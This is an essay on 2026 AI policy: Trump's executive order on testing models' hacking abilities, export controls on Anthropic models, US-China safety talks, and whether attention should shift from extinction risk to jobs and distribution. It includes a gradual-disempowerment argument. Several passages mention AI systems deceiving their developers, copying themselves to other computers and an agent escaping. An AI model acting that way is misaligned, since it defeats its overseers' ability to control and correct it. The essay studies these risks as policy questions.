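Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a sharp break with the previous year. In practice it was, because an administration that had promised to get out of the industry's way now wanted to look at its best products first. But the order's stated concern was cyberattacks, and it doesn't mention extinction, alignment or loss of control. It covers models based on their skill at hacking, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking.

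The order also does not address what companies do with a model before they offer it to anyone. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, noted that Anthropic's staff had used its Mythos model for about a month before the government knew it existed. People who expect the decisive danger to arise inside AI companies would want the government to know much sooner.

The timing suggests that AI's cyber capabilities prompted the order. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its skill at hacking, and the Internet Governance Project has "no doubt" that the model's ability to find software flaws inspired the order. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks after Trump signed the order, so that incident can't explain it.

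It probably doesn't explain the next step either. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed the testing framework, weeks after the break-ins. But Trump's order had set a 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August, so officials would have been working to that date even if no agent had escaped.

The White House still hadn't published the completed framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell how it worked. Critics cited by the Internet Governance Project doubted that it was really voluntary, because business customers might refuse to buy a model that hadn't passed federal review. They also objected that companies would be judged by secret standards with no way to appeal. In October the Federation of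 American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The controls took both models offline until 30 June. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before they were imposed.

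This is the most forceful action the American government has taken against a frontier model, but its terms suggest a worry about a foreign rival getting hold of a powerful tool, rather than about extinction. Americans could have kept using the two models if Anthropic had been able to identify which users were American. A model that might escape human control would be dangerous no matter who used it. People who fear extinction might therefore be wrong to count the action as a success.

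The episode showed that the government can take a leading model offline within hours under existing law. People who want a legal power to pause AI can now cite it as a precedent, as can people who fear that officials would use such a power without explaining why.

### The "hoax" and the meeting on 29 September

Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump wrote that the prospect of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", in a post quoted by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

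Basu (2026) explains in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the case for speed suits Trump so well because it offers him a race that America is winning, enormous buildings, a rising stock market and a set of experts to defy. Sacks had been telling his podcast audience that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he linked to former Biden officials, was manufacturing the panic. Trump grouped the danger from AI with the Russia investigation and climate change.

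He denied the danger, but in the same posts he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump met the heads of AI companies, and the meeting produced voluntary standards that companies can ignore without breaking the law. Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, when warnings of extinction were most fashionable in Washington. The two presidents held opposite views of the danger but reached much the same kind of agreement, which requires little of a president and which companies can accept without new legislation.

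The calls for a slowdown may have helped bring about the meeting, since they had dominated the news for two weeks. But Altman had met Trump earlier in September, according to ABC News, and regularly talks to politicians in both parties, so a meeting of some kind was fairly likely anyway. Even if the calls helped, the companies got much less than Amodei had asked for.

### China and the talks with Washington

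Chinese officials have been more willing than Trump to speak of a threat to humanity. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

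The legislative plans predate the essay. On 3 November China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up work on AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Policymakers had been preparing even earlier for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about, according to The Straits Times' September article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government framework on AI safety warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

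It is hard to say how much of this comes from the Western debate. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its officials read the same warnings as officials elsewhere. But the Communist Party had its own reasons to want control over a powerful technology, and it regulated algorithms and chatbots before most other governments did. The new standards fit that record whether or not Chinese officials believe in an intelligence explosion.

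Trump and Xi Jinping began to discuss the subject directly in the autumn, and in late September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The shared term means little, since Trump had been using it to promote a race.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes their disagreement that day. The next day, Trump said he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's record of the meeting gives little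 detail.

People who fear extinction support keeping humans in charge of weapons, but the idea also has an older source. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and generals have their own reasons to want control of their arsenals. Meanwhile, the rivalry continued, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining the goodwill from the summit.

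### The midterm elections

Trump had accused Democrats of stoking the panic over AI. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

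A few candidates did talk about catastrophe. Transformer profiled Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan who thought voters cared about existential risk, and Wiener finished first in the June primary for a San Francisco seat in the House. Leading the Future, an accelerationist campaign group, and Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, both spent heavily, though not always against each other. In Oklahoma, both planned to support the same Republican, Kevin Hern. Leading the Future also admitted that an outside vendor had run fake social media accounts for it, including one that posed as a violent opponent of AI.

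In its post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer concluded that the pro-safety groups did well and the industry groups did badly. It judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result makes strong federal legislation more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. The result also shows that people who fear extinction can gain from an election in which hardly anyone discusses it, since a candidate who promises to regulate chatbots for children may also vote for audits of frontier models.

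By June, Illinois's governor had already suspended tax breaks for data centres, and New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on building them. In a survey Transformer mentions, only 26% of Americans supported building more data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies. Yet labour unions helped defeat restrictions on them in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Construction workers gain from AI's expansion even if office workers lose, which makes it harder for unions to lead a campaign against that expansion.

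### What governments have done for workers and for sharing the gains

Very few laws or budgets come from the idea that AI should complement workers, and fewer still from the idea that the public should own part of the gains. The nearest examples are these:

| Place and year | What the government did | Was AI or automation the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | Reduced a tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points | Partly |
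| Singapore, 2024 | Gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 of credit for training | Partly |
| European Union, 2024 | Barred delivery and ride-hailing platforms from letting software alone dismiss a worker | Yes |
| New York, 2025 | Asked companies giving notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause | Yes |
| Illinois, 2025 | Let therapists use AI as an assistant but banned AI from giving therapy itself | Yes |
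| United States, 2025 | Set up a hub to study AI and jobs, and encouraged states to spend existing training money on AI skills | Yes |
| United States, 2025 | Promised $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | No |
| United States, 2025 | Took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel | No, mainly the supply of chips |

The Illinois law is the clearest case of augmentation. A licensed therapist may use AI for paperwork and other support, but a company can't sell its chatbot as a replacement. Officials said the law protects patients and the jobs of qualified therapists. Banning a substitute is much easier in a licensed profession than in an office where nobody needs a licence to write a report. One drawback of the ban is that some people who can't afford a therapist may have found a chatbot better than nothing.

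The European rule gives workers some protection against software that manages them. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Like most of the other measures, it doesn't affect what AI companies choose to build.

The children's accounts give shares to people who would otherwise own none, which is what many who worry about distribution want. At $1,000 for each of about 3.6 million births a year, they cost roughly $3.6 billion annually, about 1% of what Sanders's fund would pay out. With a return of 7% a year, each deposit would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. Parents who lose their jobs get nothing from the accounts. Congress created them in a budget law that had little to do with AI, so a small policy of this kind can pass without a distribution framing.

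The same budget law works against steering. It permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including the servers that run AI, in the year they buy it. Employers still owe payroll tax on every worker, so the law widened the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to close.

Governments have been more generous to the AI industry itself. Canada's AI strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced in June 2026, includes C$500 million for Canadian AI companies and predicts 250,000 new jobs by 2031. The draft Great American AI Act would give the federal centre that tests AI models $100 million a year and require audits for catastrophic risk, while on jobs it offers ways to better understand AI's effects.

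### Why catastrophe got rules and work got studies

Lobbying explains some of the difference, though less than either side claims. It delayed Trump's order by 12 days and narrowed it. But Sacks and the executives couldn't stop the order, because chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross revived it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thought the order was a mistake, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent". The three officials were responsible for running the White House, protecting the financial system and defending networks, so they had reason to worry about a model that could break into banks even if they had never considered extinction.

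Rivalry with China has pushed policy toward both faster AI development and tighter controls. It gave Trump his main argument against a slowdown and gave the Commerce Department a reason to restrict Anthropic's models. It also gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to talk, since each would be in danger if the other lost control of a powerful system. Because the rivalry can explain all three responses, it is a poor guide to which one a government will choose next.

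Cost is a simpler explanation. Publishing a safety plan costs a company a few salaries, and testing a model's ability to hack costs the government little. A tax system that favoured hiring, or a public stake large enough to support people without work, would take money from identifiable taxpayers or shareholders, who would fight it. Politicians are also reluctant to spend heavily on mass unemployment before it happens, and American unemployment was still 4% in November.

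People worried about catastrophe also had bills ready. The 2023 extinction statement contained no policy, but within a year the organisation behind it was sponsoring SB 1047. *We Must Act Now*, written by economists, came with no bill for legislators to introduce.

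## Whether attention should move from extinction to work and distribution

Some people think researchers, foundations and governments should put less effort into preventing extinction and more into jobs and incomes. Newspapers have written more about AI's economic effects than about extinction, but governments have passed more rules to prevent catastrophe than laws to help workers.

Those who favor shifting attention to work and distribution point out that AI's economic effects could reach almost everyone and may already be reaching some young workers, whereas extinction may never happen. Governments have long experience of taxing, insuring and retraining people. Developers can also work out what to build from a goal such as "help nurses do more of what doctors do", but not from "don't kill everyone". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that talk of an apocalypse can lead people to accept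 present harms as necessary to avert it.

Those who want to keep the focus on extinction answer that a fair share of AI's profits would be worthless to people who had lost control of AI. They argue that extinction, unlike a bad tax law, cannot be reversed, and that workers have unions, labour ministries and the signatories of *We Must Act Now* to speak for them.

The risk of losing control of AI makes distribution policy nearly worthless only if disaster is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it is once anyone builds superintelligence. If the chance of losing control is 10%, a good distribution policy still helps in the other 90% of cases, so its expected value falls by only a tenth.

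### How soon control could be lost

A short timetable strengthens the case for focusing on extinction. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. If that is right, safety work has perhaps a year to make a difference, while a robot tax could wait until 2030. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely such an explosion is. Some considered AI's use in research a mundane extension of existing software. The report still concluded that the possibility justified preparing at once.

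Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The experts answered in three rounds, revising their estimates after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Assuming governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, they gave 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and copying itself, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for misalignment.

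The study supports the claim that serious economic harm could come as soon as a loss of control, but these similar percentages don't show that the two would be equally bad. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Two million people who each lost $50,000 in pay would reach the financial threshold, and a government could compensate them. The experts also answered in late 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

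*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends setting priorities by urgency as well as potential consequences. It bases urgency on the harm already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how long people have to intervene. People who want to shift attention to work and distribution tend to stress the harm already occurring, while those who put extinction first stress how little time may be left to intervene.

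But workers may also have little time to secure a share of AI's gains, if they can bargain for it only while employers need them. Some economic losses may therefore be hard to repair later, though a country can still try again after a political defeat.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can worry about both problems, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. A simple model illustrates what a sensible division of its money would depend on, though nobody has measured the model's inputs.

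Let a be the share of effort that goes to extinction, and let the rest, 1 − a, go to work and distribution. Each cause has diminishing returns, because the first researchers take the most promising projects. The total benefit is:

A√a + B√(1−a)

The best split is the one where moving a little more effort either way would gain nothing. At that point the two marginal benefits are equal:

A / (2√a) = B / (2√(1−a)), so a/(1−a) = (A/B)²

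| A compared with B | Share for extinction | Share for work and distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as large | 80% | 20% |
| Three times as large | 90% | 10% |

A (for extinction) and B (for distribution) each depend on how much is at stake and how much effort can achieve. Suppose extinction would be 100 times as bad as a badly divided economy, but a year's work on preventing it removes only a fiftieth as large a share of the problem as a year's work on distribution. A is then twice B, and the best split of effort is 80:20 in favour of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse could still favour an even split if they also thought nobody knew how to prevent it.

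Two economic studies suggest that heavy spending to reduce AI's extinction risk could be justified. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of national income a year. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% was justified even if future generations were given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts justified spending at 10% of consumption or more, even for people who think the risk is very low.

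The second study is about how much people should pay to remove the danger completely, and Jones's result depends on how effective the spending is, so neither shows what a foundation's next million dollars would achieve. Doubts about the danger also make A smaller. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments for AI extinction are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Effort moved away from extinction risk might therefore go to fighting malaria rather than to helping workers.

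The model can also be applied to the current division of attention. In Allaham and colleagues' count of news articles about AI's harms, 25% covered economic risks and 7.2% covered existential ones, a split of roughly 78:22. That split would be ideal if effort on work and distribution achieved nearly twice as much as the same effort on extinction. Anyone who thinks the two causes are equally promising should have wanted more coverage of extinction. The balance may be quite different in research and legislation.

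If A is three times B, an even split achieves 89% of the best possible result, and giving everything to extinction achieves 95%. Moderate errors therefore reduce the result by fairly little, which is a reason not to spend years arguing about the exact split.

The 90:10 split depends on the model's assumption that returns grow with the square root of effort. If returns were constant, so that the hundredth researcher achieved as much as the first, all the effort should go to whichever cause had the larger value. If returns diminished faster than in the model, a threefold advantage would justify a more even split.

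The total effort devoted to extinction and to work can also grow. One per cent of American national income is roughly $300 billion a year, and the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has put into alignment research is about a thousandth of that. A government persuaded by Jones could greatly increase spending on preventing extinction without cutting what it spends on workers.

### Which policies governments could pass

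*Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that extinction warnings divert money and attention to rules nobody can design, because the superintelligence they are meant to control doesn't exist yet. But in the past two years, California has written rules for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators work among its staff. Neither step required a superintelligence to exist first, though nobody knows whether such measures would contain one.

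How feasible a policy is depends more on what it requires of powerful people than on whether it addresses extinction or work and distribution. A worldwide ban is far harder to achieve than a reporting law, and a tax system that could support people without work is far harder to achieve than a retraining programme.

Workers have many advocates, but the economists' statement did not include draft legislation. A small team that drafted a workable change to payroll taxes might achieve more than another open letter about either danger. The best case for redirecting attention is probably for neglected work like this, which costs little and doesn't require anyone to stop studying alignment.

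### Whether a coalition needs a positive goal

People who favour shifting attention to work and distribution often argue that a movement can't survive on fear alone. They can point to the economists' statement, whose goal of AI that complements humans attracted signatories from the left and the right.

But Axios called that text "tight and vague", and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence attracted a similarly mixed group with a goal that was only to prevent something.

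Keeping a coalition together is harder than forming one. Governments may be able to ban one dangerous activity without agreeing on what makes a good life. Under a ten-year delay like the one in Plan A, people would have to give up benefits every year, and they would probably want something in return. Cheap medicine or a yearly payment could help keep their support. The goal of making AI complement workers would help for a while, but it would give little guidance once machines could do every task.

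### Gradual disempowerment

The choice between the two causes would be less stark if losing work could itself lead to a permanent loss of control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could. In their scenario no machine has to rebel, and each AI system may do what its user asks. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
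2. People keep these systems on their side partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without them. A treasury needs taxpayers with jobs, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.
3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and people have less money and influence with which to correct them.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
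5. The trouble spreads. Companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, possibly for good.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but no longer direct the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a country that looks rich.

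The mechanism resembles Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, but the machines' owners may lose too. A company whose directors insist on understanding every decision could fall behind one that lets AI decide. Shareholders would still own the company but have little idea what it was doing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegating decisions, which people do all the time, becomes an existential danger only if they permanently lose any realistic way to take the decisions back. Neither a badly designed welfare system nor thirty years of high unemployment that voters eventually ended would qualify.

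Redistribution does not fully address this danger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state taxes AI and pays its citizens, they will depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. They compare such a state to rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their people. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens.

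Passing the tax early makes sense, but its revenue would be much like oil money. *Position* wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have used oil income to provide generous public services while allowing citizens little political power, which is much closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such an income if they are in place first.

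*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses how the law should treat AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only if those companies had earned trust. Pensioners offer some support for this argument, since they do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in most rich democracies. However, those countries still need human workers, officials and soldiers, and nobody knows how much a vote would count in a country that didn't.

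### A critique of the gradual story

Jedlička draws on history to argue that such stories leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be skilled professionals who are better able to organise. Jedlička expects them to clash with an "AI-loyalist" bloc whose livelihoods depend on the industry, especially if governments provide neither redistribution nor protected jobs.

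Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of employment protection, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. AI's spread could stall in one place and continue in another, which makes a "global and permanent" loss less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

The most original idea in Jedlička's critique is the "social singularity", a point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superintelligence that they change its course before it exists. The moratorium on new data centres that New York's legislature passed might be a very small example, although public anger about data centres had more to do with electricity bills than with superintelligence.

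Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but a weaker reason to think their resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was brief, and a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Jedlička doesn't rule out a permanent loss of control or an attempted takeover by AI. If resistance is most effective early, the critique is another reason to protect workers' bargaining power soon.

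### Policies that serve both aims

Campaigners on each side have already taken up some of the other's concerns. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, warning that the systems he wants to prevent would bring far greater inequality, and perhaps mass unemployment, too quickly for society to adjust. In September Amodei listed both serious economic disruption and loss of control among the dangers of AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that works mainly on issues such as jobs and health care, has asked Congress to act on automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

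Amodei's outline for legislation would slow the automation of AI research by requiring a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). A wait gives researchers time to examine a model and may give workers and schools longer to prepare for its successors. It does not help workers whose employers can replace them with a model already on sale.

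The government could instead tell companies how to use their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their chips for outside customers and for safety research, leaving the rest for improving capabilities. A company that had to reserve every chip for customers would have to pause its frontier research. Such rules could let people use existing AI while slowing the arrival of more dangerous systems. But giving customers more chips could also speed up the automation of office work, so a policy that improves safety might harm some workers.

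In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up chips for safety. The model starts with a lab that devotes 50% of its computing power to capabilities, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, and would reach AI better than top experts in 18 months. In one version, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use over that period, and much of the extra safety work happens early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. These starting figures are assumptions, so the results don't measure how dangerous AI is. If the assumptions hold, a modest sacrifice by customers could greatly reduce the risk without delaying new capabilities.

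Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays everything the finished AI could do for customers. Gan finds that this choice sacrifices less when customers couldn't use most of the chips that capability research would later free up.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends publishing information about how far AI companies have automated their own research, so that outside experts can study the trend. The Institute for Progress also wants the United States and China to prepare ways to verify what companies do. The published information could also help economists, because AI laboratories may be among the first workplaces where machines do most of a highly skilled job. Kulveit and colleagues would add measures of AI's share of the economy and of how many major company decisions AI makes.

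Disclosure is probably the easiest policy for the two sides to agree on, because they can support it without agreeing on how AI will develop. If research automation stalls, the figures will show it, and people who fear a sudden acceleration will have less reason to demand a pause.

Requiring a person to approve loan refusals or military strikes preserves a job and a chance to catch mistakes, but it provides little of either benefit if that person approves 500 decisions a day without time to read them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a related worry about augmentation, that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. A worker could become more productive and better paid but no longer make the important decisions.

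Kulveit and colleagues favour mandatory oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect both to be stopgaps. Companies will have a growing incentive to evade these measures, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. The researchers admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence.

Even with policies like these, work aimed specifically at preventing extinction is still necessary. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an opposing argument, in which AI could destroy humanity only by exploiting human weaknesses. People have good reasons to fix those weaknesses anyway, so, on this argument, they needn't spend much on guarding against superintelligence. That conclusion doesn't follow, because better institutions would help against many dangers but might not stop a system that could deceive its developers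 and copy itself to other computers.

### Where the aims conflict

Someone worried about distribution might want developers to release the weights of powerful models, so that a few companies don't control everyone else's tools. But a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so it couldn't fix a dangerous flaw in those copies. Both concentrated control and unfixable flaws become more serious concerns as models become more capable.

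A compromise is to let everyone use a model while its developer keeps the weights. This preserves the option of switching the model off, but one company, or a government that can give it orders, then decides who gets access. Customers went 18 days without Anthropic's models, which showed how quickly they can lose access. Restricting access is also risky because it can centralise power, which the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study ranked among the five most severe risks.

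Growth and delay conflict more directly. Suppose the public owns a tenth of companies whose profits would rise from $1 trillion to $2 trillion next year. Delaying that growth by a year would cost each American about $294. That is a small price for a real reduction in the chance of disaster, but a pure loss if the delay doesn't reduce it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want to benefit from growth and abundance "need to avoid the risks involved". People who have already lost their jobs would still need an income during the delay.
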